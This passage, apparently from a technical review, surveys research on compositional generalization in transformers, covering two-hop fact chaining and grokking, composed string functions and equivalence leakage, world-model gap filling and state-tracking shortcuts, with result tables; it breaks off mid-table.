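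However, the model's design made sharing likely. It had only one MLP, which left few other places for a second adding circuit to form. A larger model has many MLPs and could learn to add separately for each form of input.

Exoo and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why lookup follows addition. They prove that, in a simplified model that can already add, the first training step on sums with one variable mainly strengthens the link between a variable and its assigned number. The proof also assumes that the first layer already works, so it explains how lookup can build on addition but not why addition comes first.

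The detailed analysis of the circuit comes from a single training run. In a second run, accuracy made the same jumps at different times, and a different variable caused the late errors. Exoo and colleagues report that the attention patterns are consistent across random starting values, and they expect the rest of the analysis to hold too. But matching accuracy curves are weak evidence that it will, since the networks of Zhong and colleagues all reached perfect accuracy and still differed internally.

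## Chained facts: perfect on new pairs, zero on new facts

The model that added numbers through variables could read each variable's value in its prompt. Language models also answer questions from facts stored in their parameters, and some questions require combining two facts. To answer "When was Barack's wife born?", a model can look up that his wife is Michelle, then that Michelle was born in 1964. Researchers call this two-hop composition because it takes two lookups, or hops. Michelle is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer.

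A direct model, one trained to give only the final answer, has to find the bridge entity without writing it down. This can be hard even when all the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu reports that models with 8 billion parameters did not reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question about three people's birth years.

### Two tests on 40,000 facts

The founding experiment on stored facts, from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), uses an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, each pointing to a random entity, which makes 40,000 single facts. Every entity and relation is one token. Written this way, the single fact above would be "Barack, wife, Michelle" and the chain "Barack, wife, born in, 1964". An eight-layer transformer has to predict the last token.

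The model trained on all 40,000 single facts. It also trained on 273,600 chains, but these used only 38,000 of the facts, called the practised facts below. The other 2,000 are isolated facts, which the model saw only alone, much as Lake and Baroni's networks saw "jump". There were two tests:

- New pairs: chains of two practised facts that the model had not seen together.
- Isolated facts: chains of two facts that it had seen only alone.

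The first is an in-distribution test, because the training chains were a random sample of the chains of practised facts. The second tests whether the model can chain any fact it has learned.

Accuracy on the training data passed 99% after about 14,000 steps. Accuracy on new pairs had not exceeded 9.2% by then, but it became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps, which makes this a case of grokking. The model never succeeded on isolated facts, even after 2 million steps. Larger models learned in fewer steps, and giving each entity a two-token name slowed learning, but neither changed the outcome. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later trained a similar model for 3.5 million steps, with batches eight times as large, and it also failed on isolated facts.

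### Following a question through the layers

Wang and colleagues traced how the trained model answers chains. For "Barack, wife, born in", the steps would be these:

1. In the layers up to layer 5, the position of "wife" takes in "Barack" through attention and looks up the first fact. By layer 5 its activation represents Michelle.
2. The position of "born in" meanwhile keeps hold of its own relation.
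3. In layers 5 to 8, the position of "born in" takes in Michelle from the position of "wife" and looks up the second fact.
4. The last layer's activation at "born in" gives the answer, 1964.

The evidence comes from the logit lens and activation patching. To test the bridge entity's role, Wang and colleagues patched in the activation from a run with a different first relation. This seldom changed the answer when the model had only just fitted its training data, but often did after grokking. The early model had probably memorised each chain as one item, mapping the three input tokens directly to the answer.

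The logit lens could not have revealed this change, because it showed the bridge entity at that position all along. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at "wife" is the same whether the input stops there or continues with "born in". The model also trains on the short version, where the correct next token is "Michelle". In that paper's models, the logit lens showed the bridge entity in 92.1% of cases for practised facts during the memorisation phase.

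Ye and colleagues therefore used a stricter patching test. Suppose they copied the activation for Michelle into a question about where Tom's boss lives. If the model uses that activation as a bridge entity, it should answer with where Michelle lives. Such patches almost never changed the answer in this way during memorisation, but they did once the model could handle new pairs.

The circuit also explains the failure on isolated facts. The second lookup happens in the upper layers, so the second fact has to be stored there. Training on chains puts a copy of a fact in the upper layers only if the fact serves as a second hop. Isolated facts never do, so they are stored only in the lower layers. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the model still finds the right bridge entity for these questions and still carries the second relation to layer 5. It fails because the upper layers don't contain the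 second fact.

### What each circuit has to store

Wang and colleagues explain the late improvement by comparing two circuits that fit the training data equally well. The memorising circuit stores every single fact and every chain:

40,000 + (38,000 × 7.2) = 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 items

The generalising circuit stores all the single facts in the lower layers and, in the upper layers, a second copy of those that serve as second hops. It therefore stores at most 80,000 items, twice the number of single facts. Since only practised facts serve as second hops, the limit here is lower, at 78,000.

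The number 7.2 is the ratio of chained to practised facts. The next table shows the same calculation for other ratios that Wang and colleagues tried. The last column is based on about 722,000 possible chains, since each practised fact leads to an entity with about 19 practised facts of its own.

| Ratio | Items to memorise | Items for the generalising circuit | Share of possible chains in training |
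|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 245,200 | at most 78,000 | 28% |
| 7.2 | 313,600 | at most 78,000 | 38% |
| 9.0 | 382,000 | at most 78,000 | 47% |
| 12.6 | 518,800 | at most 78,000 | 66% |
| 18.0 | 724,000 | at most 78,000 | 95% |

A higher ratio gives the memorising circuit more facts to store but hardly affects the generalising circuit. If training favours the more efficient circuit, a higher ratio should speed up grokking, and it did. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on new pairs reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data. More weight decay also sped up grokking. Both results fit the argument, although counting facts is only a rough way to measure a circuit's efficiency.

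The argument also predicts the failure on isolated facts. Copying them to the upper layers would use more parameters without lowering the training loss.

Wang and colleagues conclude that grokking depends on the mix of training data, not its size. When they enlarged the world but kept the ratio at 9, the model generalised at the same pace relative to how fast it fitted its training data. But this also kept the share of possible chains at 47%, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the ratio from that of the share. Nor does it conflict with the results of Power and colleagues, whose tables had a fixed size, so more data always meant a larger share.

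Ordinary collections of facts have far fewer chains. Zhang and colleagues cite a ratio of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of two-hop questions based on Wikipedia. They also cite an experiment that added facts to raise the ratio to 6.25. A model could then handle new pairs but not isolated facts.

### Why comparing two people is easier

Models can sometimes use isolated facts. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare attributes, for example to say which of two people is older. The data covered 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and every attribute had one of 20 values. The model again saw some facts only on their own. It grokked as before, but this time it also succeeded on comparisons between isolated facts.

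Comparisons differ because neither lookup depends on the other. To compare Barack's age with Michelle's, the model can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers. The upper layers then compare the two values and do not need to store any facts about people. Each attribute has only 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of values, and comparisons of practised facts are numerous enough to cover these many times over.

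In composition, the model has to find Michelle before it can look up her birth year. By then the activations have passed through the layers that store every fact.

### Only the second hop fails

A chain of two isolated facts could fail at either hop. Ye and colleagues separated the two by also testing chains that combine one isolated and one practised fact. Zhang and colleagues repeated these tests and then trained a looped model, which uses the same layers twice:

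| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | near 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | near 0% | 84% |

An isolated fact can therefore work as a first hop, though the standard model learns this later than it learns new pairs. It never works as a second hop. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed every training chain that used certain practised facts as second hops, but still allowed those facts as first hops. The model failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts as second hops. It can therefore use a fact as a second hop only if it has practised the fact in that role.

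Ye and colleagues call the success on first hops illusory. They argue that the model succeeds because single facts and chains share the same activation at the first relation, and because training gradually makes all activations for the same entity alike, not because it applies a general rule to isolated facts. The effect is fragile, since it appeared when 80% of the facts were practised but not when 50% or 30% were. Still, "illusory" seems too strong, because the model does find the right bridge entity and use it, however that ability arose.

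Zhang and colleagues explain that training on "Michelle, born in, 1964" teaches the upper layers nothing useful because the lower layers find 1964 by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8, the model still answered single facts almost as well as before. For chains, blocking attention from the second relation to the first in the same layers cut accuracy to nearly zero.

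They also tested the explanation by training the upper layers on the isolated facts. After each pass through the data, they fed single facts, including the isolated ones, straight into layer 5. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on chains with a practised fact first and an isolated fact second, which confirms that the upper layers can perform the second lookup for isolated facts once trained on them. The extra training also reduced accuracy on isolated first hops from over 80% to about 6%.

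### Changing the architecture

If the model fails because two sets of layers store facts separately, one remedy is to make them share a store. Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers of their model the same parameters as the first four. The model then began to succeed on isolated facts, though much later than on new pairs.

The looped model of Zhang and colleagues has the same design. For it to work, the activation for Michelle at the end of the first round must resemble the vector that enters the first layer for the token "Michelle", so that the same layers can process either. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was 0.68 in the looped model and 0.35 at the same depth in the standard one. After each vector had passed through one more layer, the similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and about 0 in the standard one.

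The looped model's scores on chains that start with an isolated fact are 97% and 84% in one part of the paper, but about 80% and 60% in an appendix. Models with more layers did better, which may explain the gap. On facts from Wikidata written as sentences, two looped models got 66% and 62% of chains of isolated facts right. For this test, Zhang and colleagues limited how often any answer could follow the same pair of relations, because otherwise a model could guess the answer from the relations alone.

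In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer block on the same numbers of facts and chains, and varied how many rounds the model ran it. With one round, the model failed completely on isolated facts. With two rounds it learned to handle them after about 7,000 passes through the data, and with four rounds after about 2,000. A standard eight-layer model does as much computation as two rounds, but it failed however long it trained. It found the bridge entity and then could not make the second hop. The extra depth is therefore not enough unless the layers share parameters.

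### Changing the training data

Two other remedies do not change the architecture. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) add training examples in which the model repeats a bridge entity, as in "Michelle, Michelle". They call this an identity bridge. Their models train on these examples and on single facts, but not on chains.

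With one relation for each hop, the models answered nearly all chains correctly. Lin and colleagues explain this with a simplified one-layer model, in which each input token adds its own score to every possible output. "Michelle" raises the scores of both "Michelle" and "1964", because training contains both examples. "Barack" raises the score of "Michelle". Gradient descent tends to find solutions in which tokens share the same pattern of scores, so "Barack" also raises the score of "1964". "Born in" adds more to the scores of years than to those of people, so "1964" scores highest. They prove that this simplified model succeeds with the identity bridge and fails without it.

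The model has then linked Barack directly to 1964 instead of making two hops, which Lin and colleagues call a shortcut. The shortcut does no harm when there is only one first relation, because each person has only one possible answer. With nine, Barack has nine possible answers, and a direct link can't determine which is right. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations rose from one to nine, in GPT-2 and in three more modern designs. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting parameters recovered much of the lost accuracy.

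Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, keep the chains of practised facts and also show each individual fact in a second format, with a meaningless placeholder in front, as in "placeholder, Michelle, born in, 1964". This puts "Michelle" where the model would form the bridge entity in a chain, and "born in" where the second relation would be. The training data still contain no chains with isolated facts.

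In a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, a standard transformer trained this way eventually answered all the chains of isolated facts correctly. Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the new data:

| Change to the training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Only isolated facts in the new format | Fails on isolated facts |
| All practised facts but only some isolated facts in the new format | Partial success on isolated facts |
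| No chains | Fails on new pairs and on isolated facts |

The first result shows that putting isolated facts in the right position is not enough. The practised facts also have to appear in the same format, perhaps because they connect that format to the chains. Venuto and Venuto offer this explanation as a hypothesis. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the upper layers now store the isolated facts. In the original world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, the model improved but did not reach full accuracy in the training time available. In the small world, which has 20 relations at each hop, an identity bridge without chains gave zero accuracy.

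### Changing the output

The remaining option is to let the model write the bridge entity before the answer. Once "Michelle" is part of the text, the model can look up her birth year as a single fact, starting again from the lower layers, where every fact is stored. Zhang and colleagues report that *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Explicit CoT Training* (2025) reached nearly 100% this way on chains of isolated facts from Wang and colleagues' data set. The looped model built by Zhang and colleagues scored lower. However, the training chains must include the bridge entities, and the model has to write more before it answers.

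### Grokking without the circuit

Late success on a test does not prove that a model has formed the generalising circuit. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained transformers with shared parameters on three versions of the data. They used the logit lens to check whether the bridge entity appeared in the middle layers.

With the usual data, the model fitted its training examples after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge entity began to appear for chains of isolated facts, but the model's answers became reliable only after a million. The second version added chains that paired each isolated fact with a practised one, in both positions. Enough of these examples made the longer training unnecessary. Within 300,000 steps, the bridge entity appeared in every chain of isolated facts that the model answered correctly.

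In the third version, He and colleagues added only chains with an isolated fact in second place. Accuracy again rose long after the model had fitted its training data, but the correct answers did not come with a correct bridge entity in the logit lens readout of the middle layers. They call this fake grokking. The logit lens is weak evidence here, since a model might represent the bridge entity in a form the lens cannot read.

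A second experiment gives better evidence that the models differ. He and colleagues taught the models 2,000 new facts, along with some old facts and chains. Models with the circuit could use a new fact as a first hop almost immediately. The model with fake grokking memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones.

Even the models with the circuit failed when a new fact came second in the chain, although they found the right bridge entity. To succeed, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples with the new facts in chains. With shared parameters, a model can use a fact as the second hop without having been trained on it in that position, but in these experiments the models could not use newly learned facts this way immediately.

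## Composed functions: when an unseen combination is not a new task

A model that chains facts has to store every fact separately. In a related group of tasks, the model chains functions instead, and each function, called a module, follows one rule for all inputs. The input names the modules in order and then gives a string of letters. Suppose the modules are filter (keep only the vowels), sort (put the letters in alphabetical order) and shift (replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet), and the string is dcfoji:

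filter, sort, shift: dcfoji → oi → io → jp

shift, filter, sort: dcfoji → edgpkj → e → e

A step-by-step model learns to write every intermediate string, while a direct model learns to write only the final string. It is easy to check that a chain of modules in a compositional test never occurred in training, but the chain may still compute something the model has already practised.

### Writing out the steps

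*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) mostly uses random one-to-one maps as modules, each of which replaces symbols according to a fixed table. Each input has six symbols from an alphabet of ten. A chain has five positions, and each position has its own four maps plus the identity, which changes nothing, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 chains.

A 12-layer step-by-step model trained on about 100 of the 3,125 function chains handled all of them almost perfectly. A direct model failed on new chains even after training on 2,000.

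Ramesh and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of times the model runs. A step-by-step model can apply one module, write the result and start again from the first layer. A direct model has to fit the whole chain into one pass. To apply F and then G, it needs G in a later layer than F, and to apply G and then F, it needs F in a later layer than G. It may have to learn each module at several depths, much as the models that chained facts needed a second copy of a fact in their upper layers. Ramesh and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer per module can represent a solution, so the direct model's failure must come from training.

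Even step-by-step models did not learn to combine modules when training contained only chains with at most one active module. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports something similar for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers that it generates itself. Models that had already trained on two-part arithmetic problems improved on problems with three to five parts, but models that had practised only the separate skills did not. This conflicts with an earlier study in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had.

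Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, consider tasks made of T steps, with D choices at each step. They prove that when the steps are written out, training on a number of tasks roughly proportional to D can in theory be enough to generalize to all Dᵀ tasks. With ten choices and five steps, there are 100,000 possible tasks.

### Two chains, one function

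Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, argue that the success of direct models depends mainly on a property of the test that earlier work had overlooked. They call two chains F and F′ composition equivalent if

F(x) = F′(x) for every input x under consideration.

Take a module called mode, which returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first one if there is a tie:

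sort, mode: wjdnke → dejknw → d

mode, sort: wjdnke → d → d

Sorting does not change how often a letter occurs, and a single letter is already sorted, so these two chains agree on every string. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test, the test chain is new but its function is not. The degree of shared equivalence is

δ = test chains with an equivalent chain in training / all test chains.

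If two out of five test chains have an equivalent in training, δ is 0.4.

The identity module creates many such pairs. In a variant of their task, Ramesh and colleagues used the same four maps at every position. There are still 3,125 chains, but moving the identity to another position often doesn't change the function, so there are only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 distinct functions.

Pruthi and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on chains of two to six different modules, using two benchmarks. The modules in the uniform benchmark are six random one-to-one maps, and the researchers checked on 1,000 strings that no two chains computed the same function. The modules in the diverse benchmark are shift, sort, mode, filter, concatenate (join two strings) and union (join them but drop repeated letters). The main tests used 80% of the chains for training and the rest for testing.

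On unseen chains of random maps, the direct models scored exactly 0% at every length. The same models scored 90 to 100% when applying chains from training to new strings, so an in-distribution test would have missed the failure. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on the unseen chains. Larger, 12-layer models showed the same pattern.

When Pruthi and colleagues padded the chains with identity modules, the direct models also became nearly perfect. Ignoring the identity is correct, but a model can learn to do that without learning to combine the other modules. An identity module can go in seven places in a chain of six maps, giving seven equivalent chains, and the models still had to train on four or five of them before they could handle the rest.

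To isolate the effect, the researchers grouped the six-module chains of the diverse benchmark into equivalence classes. They then varied how many test chains had a member of the same class in training:

| Test chains with an equivalent in training | Direct model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Accuracy also rose with sharing in Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained language model that Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned on this task. The rise is not proportional. If all test chains with an equivalent in training were equally easy, 50% sharing would give about 39% accuracy. They report that some classes are too small to learn from and that some equivalences hold for only part of the inputs. That explains why accuracy stays below 100% and may also explain the slow start.

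### Chains that agree only sometimes

The classes in that experiment depend on a threshold. Pruthi and colleagues ran every pair of chains on 1,000 random strings and linked two chains if their outputs matched often enough. A class contains all the chains that such links connect, directly or through other chains. The researchers then repeated the experiment with stricter thresholds:

| Matching outputs needed for a link | Accuracy with no shared classes | Accuracy with all classes shared |
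|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

With the 95% threshold, two chains that agree on 90% of strings can fall into different classes. A direct model could treat one as the other and still be right 90% of the time. This is why accuracy is 84% in the last row even though the test supposedly contains only new functions. An experimenter who removed only near-exact duplicates would conclude that the model can combine modules in new ways.

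The 1% threshold has the opposite problem. If A sometimes agrees with B, and B sometimes agrees with C, then A and C are in the same class even if they never agree. The 720 possible chains form only 14 classes. In one class, the chains usually end with union and then concatenate, so keeping that class out of training may also remove many examples of that ending. This could explain part of the drop to 4%. The 0% on random maps is cleaner evidence, because the test chains there were a random sample.

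*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) takes a simpler precaution with a set of 21 string functions. It leaves out functions that duplicate another on the inputs used, and it puts all orderings of the same functions in either the training set or the test set. This would keep "sort, mode" and "mode, sort" together, but equivalent chains made of different functions could still be split between the two sets.

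### Where a module has appeared before

Pruthi and colleagues identify a second influence, module coverage, meaning how well the training data cover the positions and neighbours that each module has in the test. They measure the mismatch with two quantities:

D(position) = (1/k) · Σⱼ Σₘ p(m,j) · log₂ [ p(m,j) / q(m,j) ]

D(pair) = Σ p(m,m′) · log₂ [ p(m,m′) / q(m,m′) ]

Here k is the chain length, p is a share of the test data, and q is the same share of the training data. In the first formula, p(m,j) is the share of test chains with module m in position j. In the second, p(m,m′) is the share of neighbouring pairs in test chains that are m followed by m′. Both quantities are zero if the training and test shares match, and grow as they diverge.

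*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides a small example with two modules: ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and rotate, which moves the first letter of the string to the end. Two modules form four chains of length two. The model trained on three of them and was tested on the fourth, rotate followed by rotate. If the three training chains are equally common, rotate comes first in a third of the training chains and in all of the test chains. The first position therefore contributes 1 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The second position contributes the same, so D(position) is 1.58 bits. D(pair) is infinite because rotate never follows rotate in training.

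Although the model wrote out its steps, it got only 0.01% of the test examples completely right. It always performed the first step correctly but almost always gave the wrong final answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues think it continued with the most similar chain from training. Three training chains give a step-by-step model too little variety to learn that any module can follow any other.

Pruthi and colleagues varied coverage gradually. At each position they made some modules more common in training and the others more common in the test, with sampling weights differing by a factor of up to 220. As D(position) increased, accuracy fell for direct and step-by-step models on both benchmarks. The skewed sampling also reduced the number of different chains, in one case from 360 to 50, so the researchers ran controls with equally few chains but no mismatch. Comparing against these controls, they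 found that position still mattered, although on the diverse benchmark the loss of variety accounted for part of the effect. Unfamiliar neighbours did less harm on the uniform benchmark, where accuracy fell only when some pairs were almost entirely missing from training.

Ramesh and colleagues had seen an extreme case of this. When each map appeared at only one position in training, their step-by-step models could not use it at another. Adding 100 chains with maps in other positions helped only partly. A model that writes out the steps doesn't have to compute a whole chain in one pass, but it can still fail to apply a map outside its usual position.

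### Right answers after the wrong steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues also trained a model only on ROT13 followed by rotate, and tested it on the reverse order. For APPLE, the two orders give:

ROT13, rotate: APPLE → NCCYR → CCYRN

rotate, ROT13: APPLE → PPLEA → CCYRN

The model got every final answer right but every written step wrong. Its final-answer accuracy was therefore 100%, while its full-trace accuracy, the share of examples in which the answer and every step are right, was 0%. It had applied the modules in the trained order, which happens to give the same result. For two modules whose order matters, doing this would produce wrong answers.

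A gap between the two scores is a sign of a shortcut because a model that carried out the requested steps would get both the steps and the answer right. Pruthi and colleagues found such a gap in step-by-step models on the diverse benchmark, but the two scores were identical on the uniform benchmark. They conclude that equivalences encourage these models to reach the answer without carrying out the steps.

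The gap may have another cause. Suppose a model shifts dcfoji and writes edgpkq instead of edgpkj. If the next module is filter, both strings become e, and the error doesn't affect the answer. This cannot happen with one-to-one maps, because they never turn two different strings into the same one. Some of the gap on the diverse benchmark may therefore come from errors that a later module erased. One could check this by applying each module to the string the model wrote and comparing the result with the model's next step.

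Training methods can also reward correct answers reached through faulty steps. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on nested string functions of various depths. The reward depended only on the final string, so a correct answer received the same reward whether or not the steps were correct.

### A test with real programs

Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, on LiveCodeBench. They used the part of the benchmark in which the model sees a program and an input and predicts the output. Each problem has several programs that compute the same function but are often written in very different ways.

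The researchers chose nine problems with six programs each. They added four of the six programs to the fine-tuning data for none, five or all nine of the problems, while keeping the total amount of data the same. Accuracy rose substantially as they included more problems, but only slightly when they included none. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this, so the model was not simply recognising a name. Accuracy on a few functions improved even without any equivalent programs in the fine-tuning data.

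The result shows that Llama can transfer what it learns about a function from one program to another, but not how much of a language model's ordinary success with code depends on such overlaps. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control length, structure or module coverage in real programs, and do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement. Their controlled experiments cover only simple sequences of modules, without branching.

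### Inferring a pair of operators

A more optimistic result comes from Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*. The input is five numbers from 0 to 63, called a, b, c, d and u, where

(a op₁ b) op₂ c = d.

The seven possible operators, such as XOR and OR, act on the numbers' binary digits. The model does not see which two were used, so it has to infer them from the numbers, then write e = a op₁ b and f = e op₂ u, along with the operators' names. For 13, 10, 20, 23 and 9, the operators are XOR and OR, because 13 XOR 10 is 7 and 7 OR 20 is 23. The model should write 7 for e and 15 for f, because 7 OR 9 is 15.

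Gray trained small transformers on 48 of the 49 ordered pairs of operators and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every pair. Average accuracy on the missing pair was 41.8%, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2% across pairs. Accuracy on the pairs in training was 88 to 94%. The best interpolation baseline, kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similar training examples, averaged 4.3% on the missing pairs.

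Gray takes this as evidence that transformers can do more than interpolate. But the baseline is weak, because it works directly with the numerical values, and a small change in a number can alter many of its binary digits. A stronger baseline is a program that learns a table for each operator from the training chains and then tries every pair. It scored at least 99% on the seven missing pairs for which Gray lists results. The training data therefore contained almost everything needed, but the transformers still failed on most of the missing-pair examples.

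Writing out the calculation helped here too. On four pairs that Gray studied closely, accuracy averaged about 53% when the model wrote the full calculation and 21% when it wrote only the operators' names. The hardest of the four began with a right shift, which discards the last binary digit. Gray suggests that the model can then use an approximate version of the operator that works on the training chains but not on the missing pair.

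In Gray's main experiment, training left out part of a rule instead of a combination. A row of cells holds zeros and ones, and a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones. Training never scored the model on one of the eight three-cell patterns. Copying the answer from a similar pattern would fail, because changing any one cell reverses the answer. A two-layer transformer still learned the missing answer in 47 of 60 long runs, which covered six of the eight patterns. It had trained to predict several time steps in a row, so a wrong value in an unscored cell led to errors in scored cells later, which affected the training loss.

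### Filling gaps in a small world

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026), a model learns how actions change the state of an artificial world. One world has 1,024 states and three actions, A, B and C. Doing A and then B always leads to the same state as doing C. Detkov and Thomson removed 10% of the transitions for C from training. The model could work out each of them from the remaining transitions and this rule.

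They trained transformers on paths of two actions in two ways. In next-state training, the model sees the state between the two actions before it predicts the last one. In what they call compositional training, it still has to predict the middle state, but never receives it as input. Both kinds of model learned all the transitions in the training data:

| Training | Transitions seen in training | Unseen transitions |
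|---|---|---|
| Next-state | 100% | 0% |
| Compositional | 100% | 92% |
| Compositional, without shortcut paths | 100% | 50% |

Suppose the transition missing from training is C from state 5, and that A followed by B leads to the same end state. A path that takes A and then B from state 5 is a shortcut path. If training includes it, the model has already been trained on the answer and needs to learn only that "A, B" and "C" are equivalent, as with the chains of Pruthi and colleagues. Without it, the model has to combine A from state 5 with B from the following state, which it has seen only in separate paths. Even without shortcut paths, the model succeeded half the time, whereas guessing would be right about once in 1,000 attempts.

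Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of evidence. It was 93% on the missing transitions for C when training included 922 others, but 11% when it included 128. In worlds where repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start, no form of training worked. Detkov and Thomson also built a world in which some missing transitions depend on other missing ones. A model trained on paths of two actions got 95% of transitions right when they followed directly from the training data, 49% when they required one more round of inference, and 15% when they required two more. Training on paths of four actions raised accuracy on those requiring one more round from 49% to 95%.

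They then fine-tuned pretrained language models on facts about renamed people. After training on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", the models named unseen grandparents with 73% accuracy. Training on sentences that also named the person in between had almost no effect. As with the 92% result, the models that reached 73% had trained on an equivalent description of the answer.

### Do these results conflict?

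Detkov and Thomson found that intermediate states hindered learning, whereas Ramesh and colleagues found that intermediate results helped. The two experiments test different abilities. The step-by-step models had already learned every module and had to apply them in a new order, so each written result turned a long problem into a familiar short one. The world models had to fill in a missing transition that was only one step long. With the middle state visible, they could fit the training data using a table of known transitions, without learning how C relates to A and B.

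This table compares what was new in each test:

| Test | What was new | Equivalent function in training? | Intermediate results written? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random maps, direct model (Pruthi and colleagues) | Chain of modules | No | No | 0% |
| Random maps, step-by-step model (Pruthi and colleagues) | Chain of modules | No | Yes | Nearly 100% |
| Operator pairs (Gray) | Pair of operators, which the model must infer | No | Yes | 41.8% |
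| World model without shortcut paths (Detkov and Thomson) | Result of an action in one state | Yes, but not practised from that state | No | 50% |

Gray's result is consistent with the direct models' score of 0%, because Gray's transformers wrote out an intermediate result. They probably scored lower than the step-by-step models because they also had to infer the operators. The world models worked without intermediate results, but they had been trained on A followed by B from many other states.

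The same distinction explains why direct models could answer new chains of practised facts. The training chains used each ordered pair of relations about seven times on average, so usually only the starting entity in a new chain was new. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, describe how a model can succeed on such questions. If two beginnings have led to the same answers whenever they were followed by the same ending, the model can substitute one for the other. In their experiments, a model learned a test question sooner when more shared endings supported the substitution. Accuracy stayed at chance on questions that no substitution could reach.

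One result contradicts the claim by Pruthi and colleagues that direct models need shared equivalences. Ramesh and colleagues combined 25 one-to-one maps with 25 permutations, which rearrange the symbols without changing them. A direct model trained on 250 of the 625 combinations could handle them all. By calculation, every combination computes a different function, so no test chain had an exact equivalent in training. Ramesh and colleagues suspect the model succeeded because a map affects only what the symbols are and a permutation only where they go. Neither module needs the other's result, just as a model comparing two people's ages can look up both at once. The claim may still hold when each module needs the result of the one before it, as in the chains of random maps.

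## Longer or shifted inputs: shortcuts tied to position

A chain of functions can be as long as the input. In state tracking, each token is a function that acts on the current state. In the simplest case, a switch starts in the off position, each token either flips it or leaves it alone, and the model must output whether the switch is on or off after each token.

A person would do this one token at a time, remembering only the current state. A transformer that answers directly has a fixed number of layers, so one with 4 layers cannot use a separate layer for each of 100 tokens. It can still answer correctly, but only with a different method, which may fail when the input is longer or unusually arranged.

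### Tracking a switch in one layer

One such method is to count the flips. The switch is on after an odd number of flips and off after an even number:

| Token | flip | leave | flip | flip | leave | flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| State | on | on | off | on | on | off |

If attention gives every token up to the current one the same weight, its output is the share of flips so far. If three of the first five tokens are flips, the output at the fifth token is 3/5, and multiplying by the position, 5, gives the count, 3. The MLP then only has to determine whether that count is odd or even. One layer does all of this for every position at once.

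*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes another method, which combines the tokens in pairs. The first layer works out the joint effect of each pair of neighbours ("flip, flip" has the same effect as "leave"), the second layer combines the pairs into fours, and so on. An input of 100 tokens needs seven layers.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, study these methods for any system with a finite number of states. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. Their main theorems say how many layers a transformer needs:

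| System | Layers needed for an input of length T |
|---|---|
| Any system with a fixed number of states | Proportional to log T |
| Systems that break down into counters and resettable memories | A fixed number, whatever T is |
| Position on a line with a wall at each end | 2, with a small addition to the architecture |
| Order of five objects during shuffling | No fixed number is likely to be enough |

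The first result comes from combining steps in pairs. The second uses Krohn and Rhodes's theorem from algebra that systems can be factorised, much as whole numbers can be factorised into primes. The last assumes that two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which is widely believed but unproven. It also assumes that the network's width and numerical precision do not grow too fast with input length.

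### What training finds

To see whether training finds such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 systems, using random inputs of 100 tokens. With enough layers, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every system. Here are some of the results:

| System | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
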